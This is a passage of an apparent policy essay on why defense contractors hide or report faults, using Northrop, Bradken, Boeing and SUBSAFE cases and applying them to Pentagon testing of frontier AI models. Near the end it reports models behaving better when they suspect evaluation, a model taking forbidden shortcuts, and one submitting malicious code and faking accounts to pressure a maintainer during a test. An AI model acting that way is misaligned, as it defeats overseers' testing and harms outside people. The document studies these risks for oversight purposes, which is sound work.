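In the 1980s, a Northrop plant near Los Angeles made flight data transmitters, which are guidance parts, for the Air Force's nuclear-armed cruise missiles. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported on a lawsuit alleging that the plant, which had about 30 employees, had skipped some tests and faked the results of others. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Guilty Plea Made in Defense Fraud Case*, Howard Hyde, a senior engineer in the same operation, admitted helping to falsify vibration tests on 189 sensor assemblies for the Marine Corps' Harrier jet. Employees who skipped a test knew that nobody had checked the part properly, though not necessarily that it was faulty. This was close to deliberate ignorance, with the addition of a false test result.

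Fear of losing the contract seems a weak explanation for Northrop's conduct. The government paid $1.6 million for the Harrier sensors, a small sum for one of the country's largest defense contractors. A plant with 30 employees may have depended on such orders more than the company as a whole did. But skipping tests saves time and money on every unit, whether or not the contract is in danger.

Northrop sold these parts to Boeing, which built the missile, and McDonnell Douglas, which built the Harrier. The military was therefore a step removed from the testing, much as the Pentagon is when it uses a lab's model inside Palantir's software. Two former hourly employees exposed the fraud by suing Northrop under the False Claims Act. The company closed the plant in October 1987 and fired its manager and three other employees. Prosecutors later charged Northrop and three of its officials.

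In February 1990, just before its trial, Northrop pleaded guilty to 34 counts of making false statements and agreed to pay $17 million in fines. In return, prosecutors dropped 141 other charges. According to internal company documents that Moore describes in *MX, B-2 Investigations Cease After Northrop Admits to 34 Counts*, they also ended investigations into claims that Northrop had falsified test data on the MX nuclear missile and overcharged for the B-2 bomber.

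In July 1989 the Air Force suspended the Northrop division responsible, and it lifted the suspension in August 1991. By then Northrop had agreed to fix faulty parts in the missiles, improve its ethics program, reimburse the government for its investigation and settle two civil suits. These steps cost $21.8 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Force Lifts Suspension of Northrop Unit*. That sum probably includes the $8 million Northrop paid to settle the two employees' suit.

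The fines alone were more than ten times the price of the Harrier sensors, so faking those tests lost Northrop money once the fraud came out. But excluding one division for two years was much milder than excluding the whole company, which could have ended Northrop's work on the B-2.

### Bradken's submarine steel

Bradken's foundry in Tacoma, Washington, cast steel parts for Navy submarine hulls. Its director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, falsified test results for more than 240 batches of steel that had failed, according to the Justice Department. The foundry supplied substandard parts for 30 years, starting long before Bradken bought it in 2008. Prosecutors found no evidence that Bradken's management knew about the fraud until May 2017, when a lab employee noticed that someone had altered test cards.

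The false results from before 2017 look like one employee's doing. They spared the foundry the cost of scrapping or recasting steel that had failed, so it benefited from the fraud even if its managers knew nothing. After May 2017 the managers knew, and they had a valuable position to protect. In *Feds* (2020), the Associated Press called Bradken the Navy's leading supplier of high-strength steel for submarines. Bradken also faced the possible cost of dealing with suspect parts in submarines already at sea.

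Bradken went to the Navy in 2017, and a summary by the law firm Constantine Cannon (2020) says that the company "self-disclosed" the altered results. But prosecutors said that Bradken's first account disclosed discrepancies in its records while wrongly suggesting that they weren't the result of fraud. This was a form of concealment, because the Navy had less reason to suspect the rest of Thomas's results if it believed the discrepancies were innocent. Fear of losing the Navy's business is a plausible motive, though fear of prosecution would explain the same behavior.

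In June 2020, Bradken paid $10,896,924 to settle civil claims, according to the Justice Department's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations*. That is about $45,000 for each falsified batch. Prosecutors also charged the company with major fraud but agreed to defer the case after it admitted the government's allegations and promised remedial measures. Bradken was still supplying castings for submarines when it settled. Thomas pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced her to prison in 2022.

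The case also suggests that a buyer's chance of detecting a fault can be small, even when the buyer is the Navy, which has a special program, SUBSAFE, for certifying submarine safety. With an independent 1% chance of catching each of 240 false results, the Navy would have had only a 9% chance of missing them all. The chances probably weren't independent, because if Thomas could get around a check once, she could do it again.

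### Newport News Shipbuilding's welds

The Newport News shipyard in Virginia, owned by Huntington Ingalls Industries, comes closest to voluntary disclosure. In 2024, shipbuilders there noticed that some of their colleagues' welds on submarines and aircraft carriers didn't follow procedure. The company brought in internal and outside experts to check. Its president said some of the welders had "knowingly violated weld procedures" (Stars and Stripes, 2024), but the company found no sign of malicious intent.

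The yard had little reason to fear losing its contracts, since it is the Navy's only builder of aircraft carriers and one of two builders of submarines. However, a Navy review had found that submarine and carrier programs involving the yard were running one to three years late, according to the State of Connecticut's *Navy Review Highlights Challenges Behind Shipbuilding Delays In Virginia, Nationwide*. The most likely explanation for the faulty welds seems to be that individual welders took shortcuts, perhaps to save time. The company had a reason to keep quiet, since inspecting and repairing welds on finished ships would slow the yard further.

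The shipyard reported the defect to both the Navy and the Justice Department. The company says it did so "in a timely manner." The report wasn't entirely voluntary, because a contractor can be debarred for knowingly failing to disclose evidence of false claims. USNI News reported the matter on September 26, 2024, and the yard's president posted a public statement the next day.

By early October, the Navy had identified three ships affected by faulty welds, the carrier George Washington and the submarines Hyman G. Rickover and New Jersey. It judged all three safe to operate, according to The Maritime Executive's *At Least One Carrier and Two Subs Affected by Newport News Weld Defects*. Air Force Times' *Navy identifies three vessels impacted by faulty shipyard weld work* (2024) reported that the Navy was still examining welds on 23 other ships. The Navy secretary asked the Justice Department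 to investigate possible breach of contract and false claims, and lawmakers announced their own inquiry.

The Navy may have been right to ask for an investigation, because the yard had sold it ships with welds that broke the rules. But another contractor deciding whether to report a similar fault would have seen that the company's disclosure led within days to bad publicity and a legal inquiry, though not to any immediate loss of Navy work.

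### Faults that leave no record

These cases show that contractors sometimes conceal faults, but not how often. Outsiders never hear of a fault that a contractor hides successfully, and they usually don't hear of one that it quietly repairs. Suppose that two industries each have 1,000 serious faults. In the first, contractors quietly repair 900 and hide 100, and half of the hidden faults become public. In the second, contractors hide all 1,000, and 5% become public. Both industries have 50 scandals, although contractors in the second hide ten times as many faults.

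Deliberate ignorance is even harder to find in the record. After 1977, Thiokol scheduled no more tests of how its joint opened, perhaps because it didn't want to know the answer, or perhaps because it trusted its design. Some facts can stay hidden even when a case reaches court. Northrop's plea ended the MX and B-2 investigations, so no criminal trial tested those allegations.

Honest reports can go unnoticed too. If a customer accepts a report and lets the contractor fix the fault, neither has much reason to publicize it. Outsiders might never have heard of the Newport News welds if a reporter hadn't found out about them. The most dramatic frauds are probably unrepresentative. If the lab employee in Tacoma had noticed altered cards after two years instead of 30, the case would have been smaller and might have attracted little attention.

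### How the cases fit the model

In all four cases, the contractor's own workers did more than the buyer's inspectors to reveal what had happened. The model's chance of discovery (p) should therefore include the chance that an employee notices something and speaks up. That chance probably rises with the number of people who know. Two of the about 30 employees at the Northrop plant eventually sued, while Thomas seems to have kept her secret for decades. A frontier lab would find it harder to hide a fault if its engineers shared test results widely than if it restricted those results to a small team.

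The penalties were also small enough to make hiding a fault tempting. Thiokol, Northrop and Bradken each lost tens of millions of dollars or less, and none faced lasting exclusion from government work. Bradken's first account to the Navy roughly fits the model's prediction for cases where penalties are this low and discovery is unlikely.

The model is less accurate about who makes the decision. In the model, the contractor is a single person who knows about the fault and weighs the cost of admitting it. At Bradken and Newport News, the people who first knew were a lab director and some welders, who had their own reasons for cutting corners and may never have thought about the company's contracts. Contract loss could influence them only if it made their managers supervise them more closely. Supervision is a kind of search, so the model's condition for searching applies to it. Managers who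 expect heavy losses from what they find have less reason to check the lab's records.

The buyer is also made up of many people, and a warning given to some may not reach the others. Marshall's managers heard Thiokol's warning, argued against it and didn't pass it on. A Pentagon program office under pressure to meet a deadline could do the same with a lab's fault report, and soldiers might go on using the model without hearing of the fault.

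None of the four cases proves that fear of contract loss made a company hide a fault. Schedule pressure, the cost of rework and individual shortcuts explain much of what happened. Bradken and Newport News both learned of the wrongdoing from their own workers and then went to the Navy, but only Newport News said early on that employees had knowingly broken the rules. Newport News was also the company the Navy would have found hardest to replace, so it risked less by being frank. This contrast fits the model's prediction that companies disclose more when they have less to lose by it, but two cases are weak evidence, and Newport News may simply have had more honest managers.

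## Whether the buyer can afford to drop a vendor

A threat to end a contract is credible only if the buyer would still carry it out after finding a fault, even though that means paying another supplier or going without. The Navy could hardly have made a believable threat to drop Newport News over its welds, because it had nobody else to build its aircraft carriers.

Debarment could ruin a company that depends on federal work, but the company can ignore the danger if it thinks the government would never debar it.

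The drone lab example can also show how likely cancellation must be for the threat to work. So far the example has assumed that the Pentagon always cancels the $200 million contract when it discovers the fault. Suppose instead that it cancels with probability r. If the lab can repair the fault quietly, not looking costs it an average of $12r million and looking still costs $4.5 million, so the lab looks only if r is above 0.375. If the lab has to report what it finds, it looks only if reporting costs it a share of the contract smaller than 0.2r − 0.075. That limit falls from 12.5% when cancellation is certain to 2.5% when the chance of cancellation is 50%.

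A buyer that can't drop a vendor for a fault it discovers probably can't drop one for reporting a fault either. If the vendor is certain to keep its contract, reporting a known fault costs it only the repair bill of 5, while hiding the fault still risks the separate penalty of 100, or 20 on average. The vendor therefore reports the faults it knows about, but it won't look for others, because it pays nothing for faults it hasn't found.

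### Boeing's rockets

In 2003 the Air Force had to decide how hard to punish a supplier it needed. Five years earlier Boeing and Lockheed Martin had competed to launch government satellites on new rockets, and Boeing had won most of the work. On July 24, 2003, the Air Force announced that Boeing had held thousands of pages of Lockheed's proprietary documents during that competition (*AF announces Boeing inquiry results*, 2003). It suspended three Boeing launch units from new government contracts, moved seven of Boeing's 19 launches to Lockheed, and disqualified Boeing from three more launches.

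Boeing had lost more than a third of its launches under the contract, but the Air Force soon began making exceptions to the suspension. The first was a $56.7 million extension that kept Boeing launching GPS satellites on its older Delta II rocket, Furniss reported in Flight International. On September 30 the Air Force bought a spy satellite launch from Boeing under a "compelling need exception," according to the official notice, *AIR FORCE AWARDS FINAL EELV BUY II* (2003). The satellite had to launch from the West Coast, where Lockheed had no pad. The Air Force had promised to help Lockheed build one for $220 million, but it wouldn't be ready for the 2005 launch, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing snares Air Force deal despite ongoing suspension* (2003). In August 2004 the Air Force set the suspension aside again for four Delta II launches, described in Satellite Today's *Boeing Wins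 $54 Million USAF Launch Contract* (2004).

Officials had meant Boeing's suspension to last 60 to 90 days, according to FlightGlobal's *Manufacturer free to bid for launch contracts after 20-month ban is lifted*. It lasted 20 months, the longest for any major defense contractor up to then. The Air Force ended it in March 2005 through an administrative agreement, which let Boeing compete again under certain conditions. Boeing accepted a retired general as an outside compliance officer, reimbursed $1.9 million for the inquiry and agreed not to bill the Air Force for its legal defense. The Air Force could reinstate the suspension if prosecutors indicted Boeing or new evidence turned up, according to Jablonski's *Air Force lifts Boeing suspension*. Peter Teets, the acting Air Force secretary, credited Boeing's reforms but also said the country needed two launch systems. The Air Force expected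 to award contracts for another 18 to 24 launches the following year.

Boeing was even less likely to lose its existing contracts. In 2006 the company paid $615 million to settle this case and another over its hiring of an Air Force purchasing official. In the *Statement of Deputy Attorney General Paul J. McNulty before the Senate Committee*, McNulty said that the contracts were critical to national security and "cannot practicably be terminated." He expected Boeing to keep performing them until at least 2020. The government had also paid more for the launches it moved to Lockheed, though Boeing disputed that its conduct was the reason for the move.

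The Air Force thus carried out its threat only where Lockheed could do the work, and waived it elsewhere. In 2006 the Pentagon backed a merger of the two companies' launch businesses, which ended the rivalry that had made the penalty possible. The FTC, a federal antitrust regulator, didn't try to restore direct competition between them, because the Pentagon had concluded that the merger's security benefits outweighed the harm to competition.

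Boeing's offense had nothing to do with safety, but its first report to the government resembled the one in the Bradken case. A Boeing employee alerted managers in June 1999. The company fired two people and told Lockheed and the Air Force that it had some of Lockheed's documents, but it identified only a few unimportant ones. Lockheed discovered more in November 2001 through a lawsuit. Boeing may have hidden the rest in 1999 or not searched very hard. Either way, because its report was incomplete, Boeing faced no serious consequences for more than two years.

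### The dispute over "too big to debar"

Some legal scholars think the largest contractors are practically immune from exclusion. In *FCPA Sanctions*, a 2011 article on the American law against bribing foreign officials, Stevenson and Wagoner used the arms maker BAE Systems as their main example. BAE paid about $400 million in fines in March 2010 for corrupt practices abroad, then won more than $6 billion in federal contracts over the next year. They argued that the government depended too heavily on such companies to debar them, and that fines this small couldn't deter bribery when so little of it comes to light. They wanted the government to spread its contracts among more suppliers so that prosecutors could credibly threaten debarment.

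The available counts give their argument some support. When the article appeared, enforcement agencies had never suspended or debarred a whole company for breaking that law, according to POGO's *New Podcast*, a post by a group that monitors government spending. An OECD count of 427 foreign bribery cases, cited in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is the “Too Big to Debar” Problem a Problem?* (2015), included only two debarments. But neither figure compares large companies with small ones. A low rate for companies of all sizes would suggest that officials are reluctant to debar or prefer other remedies, and wouldn't show that size protects a company.

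Tillipman argued in *A House of Cards Falls* (2012) that Stevenson and Wagoner had misunderstood debarment, which the rules reserve for protecting the government. In her view, a company that has fired the wrongdoers and fixed its controls may no longer be a risk, and an official who leaves it alone is following the rules. Joseph Neurauter, a debarment official at the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, also denied that a company's size mattered, saying in Government Executive's *Settling Up* (2010) that he didn't worry about "how much business it does with the federal government." But an official in his position was unlikely to say anything else.

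Tillipman is right about the rule, but her reply doesn't make the threat stronger. A large contractor can expect to keep its business if it reforms, whether officials spare it on principle or because they depend on it. Her reading does help encourage disclosure, since a vendor that reports and repairs a fault has little to fear from debarment if officials care only about future risk. But a vendor that hides a fault can also reform after someone exposes it, much as Boeing did, so it may fare only slightly worse than one that reports it.

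The threat of a smaller penalty may be more credible. The Global Anticorruption Blog post considers proposals for partial debarment, which would exclude a company from only some work. The Air Force did something similar when it suspended only Boeing's launch units and, in another case, a single Northrop division. The government can also prosecute individuals. By 2010 the Justice Department was trying more people for foreign bribery than ever before, and two of the people in Boeing's hiring scandal went to prison. The government can imprison an executive and still buy the company's rockets. But a manager who merely turns down a safety test probably hasn't committed a crime.

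Low performance ratings should be the most credible penalty, because the buyer can give them without losing the supplier. Outsiders can't easily tell whether officials use ratings as a penalty, since the grades aren't public. An officer who needs the vendor's help every day has an obvious reason to grade generously.

### Replacing Claude

A frontier model seems much easier to replace than a launch pad, which takes years to build, because another lab's model can read the same documents and answer the same questions. In 2026, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute wasn't about a fault, but it tested how easily the Pentagon could manage without a supplier it relied on.

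At first the Pentagon could not do without Anthropic. President Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude because the model was already so widespread in its systems, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Ticong's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (2026), citing CBS News, reported that the Pentagon kept using Claude in the war in Iran after the order. Sources told The Washington Post that Claude was still a key part of the campaign through Palantir's Maven system, as Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* recounted. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic tools in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving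 to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

This use suggests that the Pentagon couldn't have removed Claude immediately in the middle of a war, even after its leaders had called Anthropic a security risk. It didn't necessarily break the order, which allowed time for a phase-out. Anthropic also made the change easier, which a vendor on worse terms with the Pentagon might not have done. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that keeping troops supplied with tools during combat was a priority, and discussed a "smooth transition" with the Pentagon.

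The Pentagon then moved fairly quickly to replace Anthropic's models. On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that the Maven work had moved months earlier. He expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), about a month past the original deadline. It's unclear whether the remaining 10% moved by then, or what the whole change cost. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion (Federal Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

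The effect on capability is also uncertain. Michael said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. But he had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, so he had a reason to praise the replacements, and users' impressions don't measure accuracy. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could match four hours of work on government systems. That official blamed the government's platform, which didn't let users build AI agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models.

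Michael called it a mistake to have relied on one model. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, on August 31, 2026. The platform is meant for more than 3 million people. An official quoted in Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, said the Pentagon wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock." With three suppliers in place, dropping one would be far less disruptive than it was in March.

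Customization and limited competition could still make a lab hard to drop. Toh and Gledhill (2025), in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, described the Army's attempt to buy augmented reality headsets from Microsoft under a 2018 agreement worth $22 billion. A congressman said that most soldiers who tried the headset had reported at least one physical impairment. Seven years and $1.5 billion after the award, the Army still had no effective prototype and was handing the contract to Anduril. A model that a lab has adapted to one weapon or intelligence system may be more like that headset than a chatbot, and so harder to replace. Toh and Gledhill also warned that the military was buying more of its AI without competition, from a market that a few companies dominate.

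Rival models may also have the same fault. If Claude, ChatGPT and Grok all invented vehicle positions when the video feed dropped out, the Pentagon would gain nothing by switching vendors. It could stop using AI for that job, but then it would lose the capability. So the threat of losing a contract is probably weakest for faults that come from the way every lab trains its models, and these may include some of the most serious alignment problems.

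### A small contract and a larger loss

To be credible, a threat to drop a vendor also has to involve a loss that would hurt it. In 2025 the Pentagon gave four frontier labs agreements worth up to $800 million in total. Anthropic's share, spread over two years, comes to at most about $100 million a year. By early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each had annualized revenue above $10 billion, so the direct loss would be under 1% of revenue. For Google, whose parent company takes in hundreds of billions a year, the percentage would be far smaller. Losing the agreement would do a lab little direct financial harm, at least until military sales grow.

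The effect on a lab's other customers matters much more. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk, he declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic" (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic replied that he lacked the authority, and government lawyers later accepted a much narrower reading of the designation. But some defense contractors had begun cutting ties with Anthropic within a week, before any court had ruled. If an order like that cost a lab 5% of $10 billion in annual revenue, the lab would lose $500 million a year, or five times the most it could earn from the Pentagon agreement.

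A loss on that scale would worry any lab, but it might not make the lab look for faults. The drone lab looked harder when exposure threatened its commercial business because it could report a fault to the Pentagon confidentially without risking that business. But the Pentagon could blacklist a lab that reports a fault as easily as one that hides it, and customers would leave in both cases. The lost business then works like a bigger contract in the model, and no contract is big enough to make the lab look if it is as likely to lose the business by reporting a fault as by not looking.

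### Dropping a vendor for being careful

The Pentagon's threat to drop a vendor is more credible when the vendor is easy to replace, whatever the Pentagon is demanding. Within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks. According to Scientific American, OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted flexibility, then hastily added limits on surveillance after pressure from its own staff and the public. So the Pentagon had replaced a vendor that insisted on limits with one that initially asked for fewer, and it did nothing to prompt the limits OpenAI added later.

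The same could happen with a safety warning. Suppose the drone lab tells the program office that nobody should use its model for targeting until it has fixed the invented positions. To an office with a deadline, this looks a lot like a vendor restricting what the military can do. If the office can pick two other models from the same menu, and their makers have reported no such problem, it may well switch. Those makers may have reported nothing because their models are better, or because they never tested them with the feed cut. If the office can't tell which, it will tend to reward labs that didn't run the test.

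Having several models on one platform could also allow milder penalties. The office could move only the video analysis to a rival while the lab repairs its model. If this cost the lab 5% of its contract, and the Pentagon reliably dropped vendors whose faults it had to discover for itself, the lab in the model would both look for the fault and report it. But the lab would have to believe that it would get the work back after the repair, and the office may not want the trouble of switching again.

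## Whether the buyer can find faults without the vendor's help

The drone lab example assumes a 20% chance (p) that the Pentagon finds a fault the lab keeps quiet about, and the result depends heavily on that number. A lab that has to report what it finds will look for faults only if reporting one costs it less than p − 0.075 of the contract. If p were 50%, the Pentagon could take away 42% of the contract from a lab that reported a fault, and the lab would still look. If p were 5%, the lab wouldn't look even if reporting cost it none of the contract.

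A vendor's own employees discover some faults, as at Northrop and Bradken. The rest have to be found through the buyer's tests or by the people who use the system.

### Why Congress wanted an independent test office

The Pentagon tests weapons in two main ways. Developmental testing looks for design flaws early, while engineers can still fix them fairly cheaply. Operational testing checks whether the weapon works in realistic combat conditions. A developmental test of the drone model might measure how accurately it locates vehicles in recorded video. In an operational test, a unit would use the model on exercise, with jammed signals and tired operators, so the video feed might well drop out without anyone planning it.

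The Army, Navy and Air Force run their own operational tests, and each has a reason to want its programs to pass. By the early 1980s Congress was concerned that the services weren't testing weapons adequately or giving it the information it needed, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025). In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. The Senate backed the idea 91 to 5. The services still run most of the tests, but the director approves the plans for major programs, observes the tests and reports on the results separately.

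One of the first weapons the new office judged was the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that Ford Aerospace made for the Army. It combined a radar with two 40-millimeter guns on an old tank chassis, and the Army wanted it to protect tanks from helicopters and jets. It did badly in early trials, but the Army put it into production anyway. A letter from members of Congress, published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), lists it among the scandals that led Congress to create the office. After more realistic trials in 1985, the office's first director, John Krings, concluded that the gun hadn't protected friendly forces effectively in simulated combat. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled it that August, after the Pentagon had spent about $1.8 billion. He said the gun wasn't enough of an improvement to justify the extra cost.

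Ford couldn't have hidden the results of the 1985 trials, because soldiers operated the gun and officials outside the company judged it. But the Army had already known about many of the problems for years. The trials probably mattered because someone with no stake in the gun reported the results to an official who could cancel it.

The dispute over the Bradley, an armored vehicle that carries infantry, was about which tests to run. James Burton, an Air Force colonel working for the Secretary of Defense, wanted to fire Soviet weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition, as they would be in combat. The Army's ballistics laboratory preferred smaller, controlled shots that would improve its computer models of damage. The laboratory thought it was a waste to fire weapons already known to pierce the armor. Burton thought this was an excuse to avoid finding out what would happen to the soldiers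 inside.

The laboratory had a point, because blowing up a few expensive vehicles produces little statistical data. However, full tests can reveal dangers that nobody thought to model. After the argument reached Congress, the Army fired on combat-loaded Bradleys and later added armor and liners that catch flying fragments. In 1986 Congress required realistic live-fire tests of such vehicles before full production. In this case the reluctance to test came from the buyer, which had thousands of Bradleys on order and could expect bad publicity if one burned.

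### Testing without a standard

Soldiers wore Microsoft's augmented reality headset for the Army in a series of operational tests and answered surveys about it. Program officials treated the soldiers' acceptance as a core measure of progress. Army policy didn't require the officials to decide how much acceptance was enough, and the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) found that they never did.

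The auditors warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on a headset that soldiers might not want to use. The Army called the warning "inflammatory," according to FedScoop's *Army's futuristic IVAS headset could be a waste of $22B*. The Army was right that it was never likely to spend the full sum on a headset that soldiers rejected, but the program still produced nearly 10,000 headsets in two versions that didn't meet soldiers' needs. Those headsets are going into storage, and the Army plans to start again with a new program, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026).

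The tests found faults, and the Army used the survey results to change the design. But the tests couldn't show that the headset had failed, because any bad score could count as a reason for another round of improvements. Suppose a test showed that the drone lab's model invented positions in 2% of dropped feeds. If the Pentagon hadn't said beforehand what rate it would accept, the lab could call this a promising result, and a program office with a deadline might agree.

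### Evidence before a submarine dives

On April 10, 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let water into the engine room. During Thresher's last overhaul, the shipyard had used ultrasound to check 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 brazed joints and found that about 14% of those checked were substandard. It didn't check the rest, which would have delayed the ship. The yard appears to have deliberately avoided finding more faults, and fear of losing a contract can't explain this because the yard belonged to the Navy.

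The Navy started SUBSAFE within months. The program covers the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out and those that let it surface after flooding. For each part, the builder has to supply what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, which is a record of a measurement, test or observation that someone else can verify. An engineer's assurance that a weld is sound doesn't count. If the record is missing, the Navy treats the weld as unproven, and the builder has to test it again or replace it.

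Separate teams then audit a submarine's records and hardware before the Navy certifies it for sea. They also audit how shipyards, suppliers and Navy offices do their work. The manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can't waive a safety requirement unless independent technical and safety officials agree. At NASA, by contrast, Marshall's managers were responsible for the shuttle booster's schedule and also decided how much of Thiokol's warning to pass on.

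The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 and didn't have SUBSAFE certification. No certified submarine has sunk in more than 60 years. That record is strong evidence that something worked, but SUBSAFE doesn't explain all of it, because navigation, training and ship design also improved.

SUBSAFE got this result from builders that the Navy could hardly do without. The Navy mostly doesn't need to threaten them, because certification depends on evidence. A yard that skips a test gets a delay and a bill for more work, a yard that finds a bad weld usually gets much the same, and neither has to fear losing the whole contract.

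Under the same approach, the Pentagon would refuse to accept the drone lab's model until the lab showed the results of tests with the feed cut. When reporting a fault costs a fifth of the contract, testing costs the lab $4.5 million more on average than not testing, so any delay costing more than that would make it run the tests. If reporting still cost the whole contract, a delay costing more than $9 million would also make the lab test, but it would then hide a bad result because hiding would still cost it less than reporting. A demand for evidence therefore works well only if reporting a fault costs the vendor less than hiding it.

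A metallurgist at Bradken's foundry supplied false test results for years, and the paperwork looked complete. Auditors who only read records will mostly catch careless vendors and miss those who lie, so they need to retest some of the parts themselves.

### How the Pentagon tests Claude

The best public account of how the Pentagon tests a language model is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit over its exclusion. Before each new Claude model goes into operational use, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test its security and evaluate its behavior. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baseline results and with what people wrote. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the evaluations and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. This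 account comes from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, but the government's lawyers relied on the declaration too.

The Pentagon has a chance to find faults before Anthropic's model reaches troops, and Anthropic can't choose the questions. At least in principle, this makes the evaluations more independent than Microsoft's or Ford's early tests. How much they catch depends on whether the prompts resemble what troops will ask and whether the Pentagon has decided in advance what result would disqualify a model.

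Once the model is running on a military system, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. The drone lab in the earlier example could spot invented positions in its own logs, but Anthropic would have to wait for someone in the military to tell it about such a fault. Anthropic can neither conceal nor report an incident it never hears about, so finding faults at this stage falls almost entirely to the Pentagon and the contractors running its systems.

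Those users may not notice many faults. Anthropic said that government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance, apart from the argument over usage limits. That could mean Claude worked very well, or that users accepted wrong answers that looked right. The order does describe one problem from 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. Users can see a refusal immediately, but they can't tell that a vehicle position is invented until somebody checks the actual location.

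### Why a model is harder to test than a gun

The Sergeant York had one main job, which testers could check by sending helicopters past it. A general model can both draft memos and suggest targets, and nobody can list everything users will ask of it. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 triggers a serious error. A test of 1,000 typical prompts would have only about a 10% chance of including such a prompt. If each of the 3 million people GenAI.mil is meant to serve sent the model a single prompt, the error would appear about 300 times.

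A new version can also make old tests obsolete. Anthropic replaces each Claude model completely with a newly trained one instead of updating it like ordinary software, as the court order explains. Last year's test results are therefore fairly weak evidence about the new model, which may have lost an old fault and gained a new one. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, though, so a good test stays valid as long as that model is in use. But labs release new models every few months, and a buyer that tested each one as slowly as it tests tanks would always be certifying an outdated model.

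The government raised this worry about replacement when its lawyers argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" version of Claude. The judge pointed out that the record contained no explanation of why the Pentagon's own testing would miss hidden biases, but also remarked that many defense software vendors could try to slip in unwanted functions undetected. If the second remark is right, p is low for deliberate tampering, whoever the supplier is.

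Testers also know little about how labs make their models. The Navy can ask for the test card of a single batch of steel, but Toh and Gledhill say that AI contractors often share only limited information about training. In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) question whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to check systems that companies treat as proprietary. Training records can show testers where to look for faults. If they knew that the drone model had learned from footage with hardly any interruptions, cutting the feed would be one of their first tests.

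A newer difficulty is that models increasingly suspect when someone is testing them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in AISI's trials a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Unlike a steel casting, which is equally strong whether or not an inspector is testing it, a model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would in use.

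A model can suspect it is being tested without changing what it does. In its own audits, Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, an earlier Claude model. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complained that the company said little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

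One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, on a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when an added line said the task was part of a benchmark. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice called the results very tentative, so they may not hold for other tasks. At those rates, a tester who ran the task five times on Fable 5.2 would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one shortcut without the added line and a 30% chance with it.

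Outside testers still catch serious misbehavior. In July 2026 AISI discovered that another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, had gone beyond its instructions during a cybersecurity test by submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). But AISI specializes in testing frontier models, and this behavior was conspicuous. A program office would find it much harder to notice a model that occasionally slanted its answers.

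### The cuts at the test office

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. An internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" there that he said were slowing the delivery of weapons to troops. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Before the order, the office had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

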